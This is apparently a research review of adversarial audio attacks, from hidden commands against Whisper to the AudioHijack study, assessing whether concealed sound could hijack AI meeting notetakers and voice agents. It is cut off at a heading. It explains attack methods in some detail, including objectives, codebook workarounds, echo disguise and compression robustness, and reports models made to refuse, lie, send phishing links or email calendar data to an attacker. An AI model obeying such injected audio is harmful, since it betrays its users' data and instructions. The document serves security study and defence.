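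In Schönherr and colleagues' first listening test, 22 people transcribed original and doctored speech. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original and 12.61% in the doctored version, and none of them picked out a hidden sentence. In a second test, 27 people compared versions directly and usually rated the original higher, so the changes were not completely inaudible. By the researchers' own measure of audible noise, music concealed the changes better than speech did. The researchers recommend hiding sentences in music or birdsong, because with speech the attacker also has to suppress the words already there.

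Qin and colleagues attacked a newer system, Lingvo, and succeeded on all 1,000 recordings when the audio was given to it directly as files. They then simulated the echo of rooms the attacker had not seen in advance. The table compares how often Lingvo transcribed the whole target sentence in those simulated rooms with how often listeners reported noise in a clip.

| Altered audio | Success in simulated rooms | Heard noise in altered clip | Heard noise in original clip |
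|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Kept under the masking threshold | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| Adapted to room echo | 63% | 100% | 6% |
| Adapted to room echo, then masked | 50% | 83% | 6% |

Listeners could barely detect one of the changes, but it failed once there was echo. The changes that survived echo were easy to hear. Qin and colleagues did not play any of this audio in a real room, and they say they had not achieved a full attack through the air.

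*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reports successful attacks through the air using phrases that, according to Qin and colleagues, were only two or three words long. In one case the change was louder than the host audio. Listeners said one clip sounded like a poor Skype connection, which would be unlikely to arouse suspicion on a video call. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, still describes attacks through the air as typically detectable by human hearing.

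A track shared as digital audio could hide words with a much quieter change than one played in a conference room, if the call software leaves the change intact.

### Whisper: silence, translation and chosen text

The successors to Kaldi and DeepSpeech cope much better with noise and unfamiliar accents. The best known is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. It tolerates ordinary noise but proved vulnerable to noise computed to mislead it. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) showed that white-box attacks could make Whisper models of every size write a sentence of the attacker's choice for a large majority of the recordings tested. Interfering with Whisper's language detection also degraded its transcripts, because the model then transcribed the speech as if it were in another language.

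In those attacks, the researchers computed a separate change for each recording. A universal attack uses one sound that works with almost any recording, so the attacker needn't know what people will say. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second clip that acts on Whisper like the internal marker that ends a transcript. When the clip is placed before a recording, Whisper writes nothing. The clip worked across different collections of speech and sometimes across languages, but it was specific to Whisper. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes a less audible version for attacking the smaller Whisper models, which keeps most of the effect.

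Whisper processes long recordings in 30-second windows, so one clip at the start of an hour-long meeting would presumably remove only a small part of it from the transcript. An attacker who wanted to remove a particular exchange would have to place the clip at the right moment.

*Controlling Whisper* (2024), a companion to *Muting Whisper*, uses a clip to change the model's task. Whisper can either transcribe speech or translate it into English, and the software that runs it selects the mode. A clip placed before French speech made Whisper translate even though the software had selected transcription. For any one recording, the output was either entirely an English translation or entirely the normal French transcript. This attack is closer to prompt injection than one that causes a wrong word, because an outsider's audio overrode the operator's setting. But the attacker could only switch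 between functions Whisper already had, and could not give it new instructions.

### Why an attack on one system often fails on another

Companies that sell notetakers don't normally publish the parameters of their speech-to-text systems. An attacker without them can compute a change to the audio using a public model and hope that it also works on the private one, a property known as transferability. Changes designed to make the system transcribe a sentence chosen by the attacker usually don't transfer. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists poor transfer to black-box systems as a limitation of existing attacks.

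An audio change that fools one model is less likely than an image change to fool another in the same way, partly because speech recognition has far more possible outputs. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) compares speech recognition with a standard image test in which a model chooses among ten labels. An English vocabulary of 170,000 words allows about 10²⁶ five-word sequences. A change that pushes two models in roughly the same direction may well give both the same wrong label out of ten, but is very unlikely to give both the same wrong sentence out of 10²⁶.

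The search also relies on quirks of the particular model. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that targeted attacks failed to transfer even between models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues tried three of their song commands on products from the Chinese company iFLYTEK. Two worked every time, and the third failed on one of the two products. None of the songs they tried on DeepSpeech worked.

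Researchers disagree about how hard it is to make an attack transfer from one model to another. *SoK* (2021), a survey with its own experiments, argues that the changes in the failed tests may have been too closely fitted to one model, and that the robustness of a change may matter more than the similarity of the two models. It cites the success on iFLYTEK of *CommanderSong*, whose songs Yuan and colleagues had designed to withstand noise. *Watch What You Pretrain For* also found targeted attacks that transferred between self-supervised models, which learn from untranscribed speech before they learn to transcribe. Poor transfer is an obstacle for attackers, but a company should not rely on it as a defence.

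Keeping a model secret offers much less protection against an attacker who will accept any wrong transcript. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) used public models, including two versions of Whisper, to compute changes to speech audio. They then tested the changes on versions of the models that they had trained further on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, which they had never queried while preparing the changes. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the change had at most about a twentieth of the amplitude of the speech. A notetaker built on a public model could inherit this weakness. The attacker could ruin a transcript but not choose its words.

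Attackers can also reach commercial systems by imitating the basic acoustic features that most speech-to-text systems depend on in some form. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KENKU*, altered audio so that these features resembled those of a spoken command, a calculation that doesn't require the target's parameters. They tested the method on eight real-world systems, five with digital files and three through the air. However, the closer the features come to those of real speech, the more likely people are to hear the command.

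### Music that people hear but don't question

In *Hearing Without Noticing?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to keep the change to the audio from attracting attention, accepting that people may hear it. They note that 46% of participants in a study of *KENKU* could identify the hidden commands. They argue that making the change quieter is not the only remedy, because people routinely ignore sounds they can hear.

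The method first finds a passage of music whose masking thresholds best cover the sound of the intended command. It then shapes the change to avoid sharp, irregular peaks, which draw a listener's attention more than smooth noise does. This differs from masking because smooth noise may fade into the background even when it is above the threshold.

The researchers played the doctored music through the air to three voice assistants: Google's Gemini, Amazon's Alexa and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. They report a 100% success rate, the same as for *KENKU* and higher than the 77.78% of an earlier method, Occam. They also report 100% with digital files against five commercial speech-to-text services. These results against black-box systems are much better than the work on transfer would suggest. However, the targets were command-driven assistants and transcription services, not notetakers,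 and a voice command is usually much shorter than an instruction to a language model.

*EvilHarmony*, a separate project, includes demonstrations against Google Assistant, Doubao's voice input and the assistant on a Microsoft Surface computer.

The listening study for *Hearing Without Noticing?* involved 200 people, and 55.6% perceived the versions played through the air as harmless audio. That is more than 20% better than earlier methods, but over 40% still did not think the music was normal. Only 10.37% detected speech, compared with more than 43% for the earlier method used as a baseline.

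In a meeting, one person who notices the hidden speech can warn everyone else. If five listeners were each as likely to detect speech as those in the study, and did so independently, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one would notice it. The real figure could be lower, since the study asked people to judge the audio, while people in a meeting are listening to something else. It could also be higher if the attacker needed several sentences.

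Choosing the music is also difficult because studies disagree about which kind hides changes best. Xu and colleagues report that dense electronic music can hide a larger change, while even a small one is noticeable in soft piano music. But in a 2018 survey by Yuan and colleagues, only 15% of listeners noticed anything abnormal in soft music, compared with 28% for rock. This may be partly because fewer listeners knew how the soft songs originally sounded. Only 13% had heard them before, compared with 33% for the rock songs. Familiarity can't fully explain the difference, though, because listeners knew the rap songs best and still noticed less in them than in rock. The survey's "soft music" may also have included fuller arrangements than a solo piano.

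The newer finding is physically more plausible because masking requires loud sound at nearby frequencies. It fits poorly with soft music playing under a presentation. Dense electronic music would hide the words better, but colleagues would be more likely to ask someone to turn it off.

### What a reader would find in the transcript

All of these methods leave their instruction as text in a two-stage notetaker's transcript. None of the speech-to-text experiments described here tested whether a summariser would follow that instruction.

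Someone reading the transcript could find a sentence that nobody spoke, at a point where music was playing. Replaying the recording would not explain it, because they would hear only music. They might easily dismiss the line as a transcription error, particularly if it was short or slightly garbled. A longer instruction with a clear purpose would stand out more, and it is also harder to embed.

An attack that mutes the speech-to-text system leaves no such sentence. Someone who attended might notice that part of the discussion is missing, but to a colleague who relied on the notes, they would look like notes from a shorter meeting. Recovering the missing part would require the original audio, which some notetakers delete after transcription.

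## Can hidden sound steer a model that listens to the audio directly?

An audio-language model works without a transcript, so an attacker can target the model's reply directly instead of trying to insert words into a transcript. Researchers showed in 2023 that this was possible with a small open-source chatbot. AudioHijack, the method behind the 2026 news reports, extended the attack to 13 open models and three commercial ones.

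### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) provided the proof of concept in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They altered sound clips to attack PandaGPT, a chatbot that accepts text, images and audio. In their scenario, an attacker sends the user a clip, the user asks the chatbot to describe it, and the chatbot does what the attacker wanted.

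Two simpler methods had failed. When the researchers mixed a spoken instruction into a clip, PandaGPT did not follow it. They also considered altering a clip until its internal representation matched that of a written instruction. But such models use separate networks to turn sound and text into lists of numbers, and the researchers concluded that no sound yields numbers close to those of a given sentence, a mismatch known as the modality gap. PandaGPT also compresses a whole clip into a list no longer than the one it uses for a single text token, which leaves little room for a sentence.

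Bagdasaryan and colleagues succeeded with the kind of search that Carlini and Wagner had used on DeepSpeech, but they targeted the chatbot's reply instead of a transcript. One altered clip made PandaGPT answer with a phishing message. Another made it write in its first reply that it would follow an instruction to mention Italy. A chatbot processes the whole conversation before each reply, so that statement stayed in its input and it kept mentioning Italy. The researchers call this dialog poisoning. PandaGPT could still answer questions about the clip, and the conversation was otherwise normal.

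The paper illustrates the method with examples but gives no success rate. The attackers had PandaGPT's parameters and did not limit how much they changed the sound. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say the attack is not stealthy, because the user could read the planted instruction in the chatbot's first reply.

### An attacker who controls only the sound

Chen and colleagues asked whether such an attack could work under more realistic conditions. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker can alter only the audio that a user asks an assistant to analyse. The user might want a transcript of a meeting or the name of a song, and may type or speak the request. Sometimes nobody has to choose the file, because agents such as OpenClaw, a personal AI agent the researchers mention, can fetch audio from web pages and messages by themselves.

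The outsider does have a large advantage in knowing the target model's full design and parameters. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that many companies publish the models they sell, or closely related ones. If a company publishes neither, AudioHijack lacks the parameters it needs to compute the attack, which the researchers list as a limitation.

Like the attack on PandaGPT, AudioHijack targets the model's reply. The attacker picks an opening for it, such as an announcement that the assistant will now search the web for something, and alters the clip until the model is likely to produce that opening. A language model chooses each token based on everything before it, including its own reply so far, so a tool call is a natural continuation of the announcement. The clip therefore doesn't need to contain a hidden sentence, and the method works even on models that can't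 follow spoken instructions.

### What the search optimises

In simplified form, the search minimises

ℓ + α × d + β × a

Here ℓ measures how unlikely the chosen reply is, averaged over many possible user requests. The term d measures how much the altered clip differs from the same clip with ordinary room echo, and the term a measures how far the model's attention to the clip falls short of a set minimum. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

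To reduce this total, software has to work out whether a slight change to the sound makes the reply more probable. SpeechGPT, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio block that calculation by the way they convert sound into tokens. They compare each short stretch of sound with a fixed list of reference patterns, called a codebook, and pass on only the number of the closest entry. This is like rounding a price to the nearest pound. A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the closest entry the same, so the calculation shows no effect until the change is large enough to switch the entry.

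AudioHijack gets around this by using a blend of codebook entries, rather than a single one, when it works out the next adjustment. Closer entries count for more, and their weights change smoothly with the sound, so the software can calculate which direction to adjust it. When it computes the model's reply, it still uses the single closest entry, as the real model will. Nine of the 13 models never choose a codebook entry and pass on continuous values instead. The remaining one, Kimi-Audio, uses both codebook entries and continuous values.

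### Competing with the user's request

A clip altered to work with one user request often fails with another. Chen and colleagues traced this to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model gave more weight to the altered clip in successful attacks, while the weight shifted towards the user's request in failed ones.

They responded by fitting each clip to 100 different requests instead of one and penalising any version of the clip that drew too little attention. To see how much each measure contributed, they attacked Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral, with and without them. Clips fitted to a single pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, succeeded with only 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour. Clips fitted to many requests succeeded with more than 77%. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points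 for clips fitted to the single pair but only 1 to 14 points for the others, so most of the improvement came from the variety of requests. Success stayed above 64% with 20 requests instead of 100, so an attacker does not need a large collection.

An attacker may find this part of the problem easier with a notetaker than in a free conversation. A product that summarises meetings presumably gives its model much the same instructions every time, so the attacker would have fewer kinds of request to allow for. Nobody has published a test of this.

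### Echo instead of noise

Making the model produce an exact sentence, whatever the user asks, requires a fairly large change to the sound, and added noise of that size is easy to hear. Chen and colleagues disguised the change as echo rather than masking it, because earlier research had found that simple filtering removes masked changes.

A single clap in an empty hall sets off a series of reflections that engineers call the hall's impulse response. Software can make a recording sound as if it had been played in that hall by replacing every sample with a scaled copy of the impulse response and adding the copies together. This operation is called convolution, and its effect is easiest to see one frequency at a time:

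Y(f) = X(f) × H(f)

A hall's echo follows Y(f) = X(f)H(f), where X(f) is the strength of the music at frequency f, H(f) describes the hall, and Y(f) is the result. If the music has no energy at some frequency, the echo has none there either. Added noise D(f) instead gives Y(f) = X(f) + D(f), so it can put sound at frequencies where the music has none, and people tend to hear it as electronic noise.

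AudioHijack divides the clip into short frames and gives each one its own impulse response. These all start as the response of a real room, and the search then adjusts them. The software smooths the joins between frames and restores the original loudness. A real room's echo doesn't change several times a second, so the result only approximates natural echo, but the penalty d keeps it close.

### Thirteen open models

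The 13 models Chen and colleagues attacked mostly have 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a few smaller ones designed for phones. That makes them small by the standards of leading commercial systems. The researchers tried to induce six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming that the audio is empty or that the model can't process it
- refusing an ordinary request
- stating a falsehood
- giving the user a phishing link
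- adopting a persona, such as a pirate
- making a tool call that the user had not requested

For each combination of model and chosen reply, the researchers altered one 15-second clip and fed it to the model as a digital file, together with each of 100 requests that the search had not used. Excluding tool calls, this gave 13,000 trials. These trials used only 130 different clips, so they are not 13,000 independent tests.

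The exact reply appeared in 89% to 95% of trials on average, depending on the misbehaviour. The researchers also used three commercial language models to judge whether the response as a whole showed the intended misbehaviour, and on that measure the averages were 84% to 94%. The difference is partly because VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the planted falsehood and then corrected it.

News reports usually give a range of 79% to 96%, as in CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*. Both figures come from the tool-call tests, which covered only three models. The 84% to 94% range better summarizes how widely the attack works.

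SpeechGPT was the exception, as the misbehaviour the attacker intended appeared in only 15% to 42% of trials. Its codebook has just 1,000 entries, while those of GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300, and Chen and colleagues believe this left the search too few options. A small codebook rounds away slight differences in the sound, including those the attacker adds, but it also loses detail that the model could use, so developers are unlikely to adopt one as protection.

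The length of the user's request had little effect on the attack's success rate, which varied more with spoken requests than with typed ones and dropped slightly when the request exceeded 100 tokens. When the researchers raised the randomness of Voxtral-Mini's word choice well above the default, the success rate stayed above 60% except for tool calls, which have to be correct in every detail and failed more often.

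These averages don't show how well music works as host audio. The researchers drew their clips at random from collections that included speech, everyday sounds and music, and some of the 13 models can't interpret music.

### Tool calls

Three of the models, Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, can use tools. Chen and colleagues gave them tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending an email. The table shows how often the altered sound led to a complete and correct action. Where there are two figures, the researchers tried the planted reply both in ordinary language and in the structured format that software uses for tool calls.

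| Unrequested action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| List calendar entries and email them | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The structured format usually worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained these models so heavily to produce well-formed tool calls that planting the beginning of one is enough to trigger it.

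The calendar attack is the most worrying of the three because the model reads the calendar and then puts what it finds into an email, giving the attacker information that was not in the audio and that they did not already know. Voxtral-Mini followed the attack least reliably because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. When it did send it, the details were nearly always right.

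### Longer recordings

Most of the tests used clips of 15 seconds, while a meeting may last an hour. Chen and colleagues' most meeting-like test used Earnings-22, a collection of recorded company earnings calls. They altered 15 seconds within recordings of different lengths and tried to make the model claim that it couldn't process the audio. This worked in 97% of trials with a one-minute recording, but the rate fell to 85% at three minutes, 76% at five and 58% at ten. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%.

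A longer altered passage seems to make an attack more likely to succeed, perhaps because it gives the search more sound to adjust. The success rate was 76% with 15 seconds altered in five minutes and 89% with 30 seconds altered in ten minutes. Both are 5% of the recording, so the altered share can't be the only factor. In a separate test on short clips, Voxtral-Mini misbehaved in at least 63% of trials with 7.5 seconds of altered speech and in at least 75% with 10 seconds. Background music could give an attacker several minutes of sound to alter, which would be an advantage over a brief noise.

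Nobody can confidently extend these figures to an hour of audio. The researchers stopped at ten minutes because their two graphics cards didn't have enough memory for more. They also used Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and one of the simplest misbehaviours. Attacks that trigger tool calls might weaken sooner as the audio gets longer, since those attacks and ones that insert phishing links were more sensitive to having less sound to alter.

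A bigger difficulty for the meeting scenario is that the attacker had the surrounding conversation in advance and could fit the altered passage to it. The search processed the entire recording, including the parts it left unchanged, which is the main reason it took 107 minutes for a ten-minute recording and only 32 for a one-minute one. Having the conversation in advance is realistic if someone doctors a recording and gives it to a colleague who uploads it to an assistant. But someone preparing music for tomorrow's meeting can't know what people will say before, after or over it. In principle, an attacker could fit the music to many sample conversations, much as Chen and colleagues fitted their clips to many requests, but the long-recording test doesn't show whether that would work.

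Meng Chen, the lead author, told IEEE Spectrum that "it takes just half an hour to train this signal", as quoted in Futurism's *The Quiet Place*. This matches the training time for the one-minute recording on the smallest model. Once the attacker has the clip, they can reuse it without further training.

### Three commercial models

Chen and colleagues also attacked three models that developers can rent: Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft Azure, and Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small from Mistral. They used downloaded models to make the altered clips, then sent the clips as files to the companies' interfaces. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended misbehaviour.

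| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming it can't process the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Making an unrequested tool call | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, the attackers had downloadable versions of the same models. The attack worked even though they did not know how the companies present tools to the model behind the interface. This is strong evidence that a hosted copy of an open model shares the open model's weaknesses, but it is not much evidence about models that nobody outside the company can download.

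Voxtral Small is a harder test because the researchers made the clips on the smaller Voxtral Mini. The two models share an audio encoder, but Small's language model is different and about eight times as large. The attack's average success rate across the six misbehaviours was 45%, compared with 72% on Mini. Success fell most for phishing links, because one wrong character makes a web address useless. The 41% rate for tool calls is still high for a model whose parameters the attackers had not used.

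For all of these percentages, the researchers tested the commercial model only on trials that had already succeeded on the downloaded model, 50 for each misbehaviour. This favourable selection is realistic, because an attacker can also test clips at home and use the best. But it means the figures can't be compared directly with those for the 13 open models.

Readers may also take the term "commercial voice agents" to cover more than the researchers tested. The researchers called the models through developer interfaces and supplied the tool definitions themselves. They did not attack a finished product with its own permissions and confirmation screens, and they leave integrated platforms and real devices to future work. The study included no dedicated transcription product, although CyberInsider says in its opening sentence that hidden commands can hijack "transcription tools".

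Chen and colleagues informed Microsoft and Mistral before publication. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft told IEEE Spectrum that the work helps improve understanding of how resilient models are, and that developers can add safeguards in their own applications. Mistral did not respond before the article appeared. In its response, Microsoft did not dispute the results and left much of the protection to the companies that build on its models. This is partly reasonable, because the application decides which tools a model may use and whether a person must approve an email. But simply warning the model about hidden instructions would help little, since such a warning had only a small effect on most of the misbehaviours in the researchers' tests.

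### Would anyone hear it?

Futurism describes the altered audio as "completely undetectable to the human ear", and the study's title uses the word "imperceptible". The evidence for both descriptions comes from software measurements, and none of the experiments involved human subjects.

To measure the changes, Chen and colleagues altered five clips each of speech, music and other sounds, using five models. They compared the echo method with two ways of adding noise, one that limits the size of the change at every sample and one that penalises its total energy. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is the power of the clip relative to the power of the change. A higher ratio means a smaller change.

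| Host audio | Noise with limited peaks | Noise with penalised energy | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 9.9 dB | 22.2 dB | 29.3 dB |
| Other sounds | 12.8 dB | 25.3 dB | 28.6 dB |
| Music | 14.7 dB | 27.2 dB | 30.1 dB |

At a ratio of 30 dB, the change has a thousandth of the music's power, or about a thirtieth of its amplitude. The researchers conclude that music is ideal host audio because its reverberation helps conceal the change.

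However, the figures for the echo method leave out the echo itself. For added noise, the researchers compared the altered clip with the original. For the echo method, they compared it with a version of the original that already had ordinary room echo. The 30 dB therefore measures only the difference from ordinary echo. If the echo had a tenth of the music's power, the ratio measured against the untouched music would be about 10 dB, however small that difference was. In the published figures for music, the echo method's ratio is only 2.9 dB higher than that of the better kind of noise, and the choice of reference could easily account for more than that.

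Chen and colleagues say they chose the echoing copy to make the comparison fair. It is the right choice for testing whether the altered music sounds natural, which is all that people who have never heard the original track can judge. Music with a little echo does sound natural, but someone who knows the song might well notice that it sounds as if it were playing in another room. The measurements support the claim that the altered music resembles ordinary echoing music, but they don't show that listeners can't tell it from the original.

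Even compared with the echoing copy, the altered speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, a program that estimates how people would rate speech quality on a scale that ends at about 4.5. On the rating scale that PESQ imitates, 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good", so this score suggests that an attentive listener would hear something wrong. The echo method still improved on the better kind of added noise, which scored 2.23. PESQ does not apply to music, the case that matters most here, so there is no equivalent figure for it.

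Signal-to-noise ratio is also a poor guide to what people notice. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) cites earlier listening research that found the ratio matched human judgements poorly.

These measurements can't show whether people in a meeting would find slightly echoing background music suspicious. A listening test with a few dozen people would be better evidence.

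### Attacks that need less knowledge, and attacks that carry less far

Chen and colleagues have released their code, so other teams can check the results. The follow-up papers from May and July 2026 discussed below tested their own attacks and did not repeat the AudioHijack experiments, so they neither confirm nor contradict its success rates. Those papers and an earlier study by Ziv and colleagues do address how much an attacker has to know about the target.

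Ziv and colleagues needed only the audio encoder to build their attack. Companies often connect an encoder from an open model such as Whisper to a private language model, so an attacker may have the encoder of an otherwise closed system. The researchers generated a spoken command, ran it through the encoder and stored the numbers that came out. They then searched for a single sound that, when added to almost any recording, makes the encoder produce similar numbers. Because they compared sound with sound rather than with text, they avoided the modality gap that had made the earlier attempt on PandaGPT fail.

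All the experiments used one open model, Qwen2-Audio, which has a Whisper encoder. The test used 1,000 recordings from each of three collections that the search had not used. The recordings included several English accents, and some lasted only a second. On average, the model wrote out the planted command exactly in 73% to 93% of cases, depending on the command. The test measured only what the model wrote, because no tool was connected that could have acted on the command. A closed product with the same encoder might share the weakness, unless its developer has retrained the encoder enough to change the numbers it produces.

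An attack made for one model may not work at all on another that shares no component with it. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to survive audio compression and tests it on three open models. Clips made for one model did not work on the other two. In the most successful test, altered music made a model checking for copyright violations report no match in every case, as long as the compression was light.

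Roh and colleagues also examined how much text an attacker can force into a reply. In 25-second music clips, planted replies of up to eight words worked reliably. Success declined at 15 to 20 words, and the attack collapsed at about 32. They tried only three clips for each reply length, so the exact limits are uncertain. AudioHijack's planted replies were also short, at one or two brief sentences. That is enough to start a tool call or insert a false decision into a summary, but probably too little for detailed instructions. Roh and colleagues also changed the audio much more than AudioHijack did. In one comparison on speech, their changes had about a quarter of the clip's power.

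An attacker can steer a model without access to its parameters by giving it real words in a form that people overlook. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu and colleagues mixed altered speech into the user's own. They tested 11 models, including ones from Google and OpenAI whose parameters are secret, and recorded which tools each model tried to use in a simulated environment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the planted instruction least often, in 27% of cases on average, while OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model followed it in 50%. Success also depended on the disguise. Averaged over all the models, instructions in a foreign language succeeded in 72% of cases and whispered ones in 6%.

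Liu and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at making out faint or distorted speech. Flash-Lite fits this explanation. It handled only 42% of ordinary requests correctly without an attack, so it may have resisted the planted instructions mainly by failing to understand them. Gemini 3 Pro handled 93% of ordinary requests correctly and followed planted instructions most often, in 69% of cases. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash handled 93.5% of ordinary requests correctly and followed planted instructions in only 45% of cases, so how well a model understands speech evidently doesn't fully determine how often it follows them.

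## Would a hidden signal survive a real meeting?

Most success rates reported so far come from sound files that researchers fed directly to a model. In a meeting, equipment and software would alter the same sound on its way to the notetaker, and people would talk over it.

An attacker could doctor a recording that someone later uploads for transcription, share audio from a computer into a live call, or play sound in a room where a microphone is recording. The table shows what the signal usually passes through on each route.

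| Step | Uploaded recording | Audio shared into a call | Sound played in a room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker, air and microphone | No | No | Yes |
| Noise suppression | Depends on the service | Yes, unless the sender turns it off | Usually on a call, less often on a simple recorder |
| Echo cancellation | No | Not on the shared stream itself | Only if the microphone feeds a call |
| Lossy compression | If the file is an MP3 or similar | Yes | On a call, and in many recording apps |
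| Resampling | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Other people talking | Known to the attacker in advance | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

The uploaded recording is the easiest route, because the attacker can work on the finished file with the conversation already in it. Chen and colleagues had this advantage in their long-recording test, and their success rate still fell as the recording got longer. Playing sound in a conference room is the hardest route if the room's microphone feeds a video call, but a phone or wearable notetaker on the table avoids the call software.

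### What the sampling rate removes

*Sirens' Whisper* used signals between 17 and 22 kHz. If an attacker shares such a signal into a call as digital audio, a speech-to-text system that works with 16,000 samples per second receives only the accompanying music, or silence if there is none, because its upper frequency limit is 8 kHz.

If the attacker plays the same signal in the room, distortion in the microphone can turn it into a voice below 8 kHz before the device samples the sound. Later resampling affects the hidden voice no more than it affects other speakers' voices.

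A telephone line carries an even narrower range of frequencies. Roh and colleagues note that WebRTC, the standard for calls in web browsers, requires support for two codecs (programs that compress and restore sound), Opus and G.711. G.711, the old telephone format, takes 8,000 samples per second and so carries nothing above 4 kHz. Speech remains intelligible at that quality, but computed changes to the audio may not survive. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes a jailbreak attack hidden in harmless recordings and tested with 23 harmful requests on three open models. After the recordings were resampled to 8 kHz, the attack succeeded in only 13% to 43.5% of cases, depending on the model.

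### What compression removes

Lossy compression saves space by storing some parts of a sound less accurately and dropping others. It tends to drop the faint changes an attacker makes, so researchers have studied it as a defence.

Roh and colleagues designed their attack to get around this. They adjusted a recording's representation inside EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound, rather than its samples, and then converted the result back into audio. Changes made this way are mostly at low frequencies, which codecs preserve best. About 88% of their energy was below 4 kHz, compared with 70% for changes made directly to the samples. While searching for changes that worked, they also passed the clip through real Opus compression at random bitrates so that the attack wouldn't depend on one setting.

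They compared the two methods on Qwen2-Audio with speech clips, keeping the strength of the changes and the preparation for compression the same for both. After Opus compression at 64 to 192 kilobits per second (kbps), the EnCodec method worked in 80% to 88% of trials and the direct method in 22% to 26%.

Their two tests with music are closer to the background-music scenario. The attacker tried to make a model declare a track human-made in one test and report no copyright match in the other. The table shows how often these attacks worked on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Omni.

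| Opus bitrate | "Human-made" verdict | "No copyright match" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| 128 kbps | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| 64 kbps | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| 32 kbps | 47.5% | 64.4% |
| 24 kbps | 35.0% | 46.7% |
| 16 kbps | 22.5% | 28.9% |

Calls typically carry speech at a few tens of kilobits per second, so the lower half of the table is probably the better guide to an ordinary meeting. Settings meant for musicians tend to use higher bitrates, so an attacker who chose them to avoid noise suppression might also get lighter compression.

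MP3 weakened the music attacks only slightly more than Opus did at the same bitrate. AAC, a format common in streaming, reduced their success rate to between 42.5% and 84.4%. With the speech clips in the banking test, AAC cut the attack's success rate on the other two models to at most 2%.

Roh and colleagues' attack had to be prepared for compression to survive it. Without that step in the search, the attack worked on every uncompressed music clip but on none that Opus had compressed to 32 kbps or less. AudioHijack's published search doesn't include this step. Its echo-like changes may withstand compression better than other kinds, but Chen and colleagues measured their success rates on files sent directly to the models, so those rates don't show whether the attack would survive compression.

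Changes that survive compression are also harder to hide. Roh and colleagues made much stronger changes than AudioHijack did, and they say only that the altered music stays perceptually similar to its genre. A track could meet that standard and still sound obviously wrong to someone who knows it.

An attacker who only wants to spoil a transcript has an easier task, and compression gives limited protection there too. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested this by adding computed noise to speech and transcribing it with a small version of Whisper. The noise raised the word error rate from about 5% to 38%, while random noise of the same size had no effect. Opus compression, at a bitrate far below what calls normally use, reduced the rate to 19%.

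The compression itself probably caused much of that remaining 19%. The computed noise raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0, an older system, from about 4% to 10%, and Opus raised it further, to 17%. Neural codecs did better, reducing Whisper's error rate to between 9% and 11%. But Prescott and colleagues found that the best settings lost most of their advantage when the attacker accounted for the codec while computing the noise.

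### Noise suppression after a real recording

Call software also tries to remove background sound. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tests a simple form of noise suppression called spectral gating, which estimates the background level at each frequency and turns down whatever falls below it. The researchers applied it to a noise they had computed to make an audio-language model produce a short phrase of their choice. They tested both the original file and an iPhone recording of it played aloud.

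With suppression at full strength, the software's default, the original file still worked in 70% of trials and the iPhone recording in none. Weaker settings didn't stop the attack. Changing the sampling rate by 20% had a similar effect: the original file always worked and the recording never did. Recording had evidently weakened the attack enough that one more disturbance could break it. A track played in a conference room would go through both recording and the call's suppression.

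The suppressors in call software are often neural networks trained to separate speech from everything else, and spectral gating is only a rough substitute for them. A suppressor that removes background music would probably also remove most of the changes hidden in it. It would probably be less likely to remove a voice recovered from ultrasound, which already sounds like speech by the time it reaches the suppressor. An attacker who shares music from their own computer can turn off suppression at their end, but someone who plays it in another company's meeting room usually can't.

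### What echo cancellation lets through

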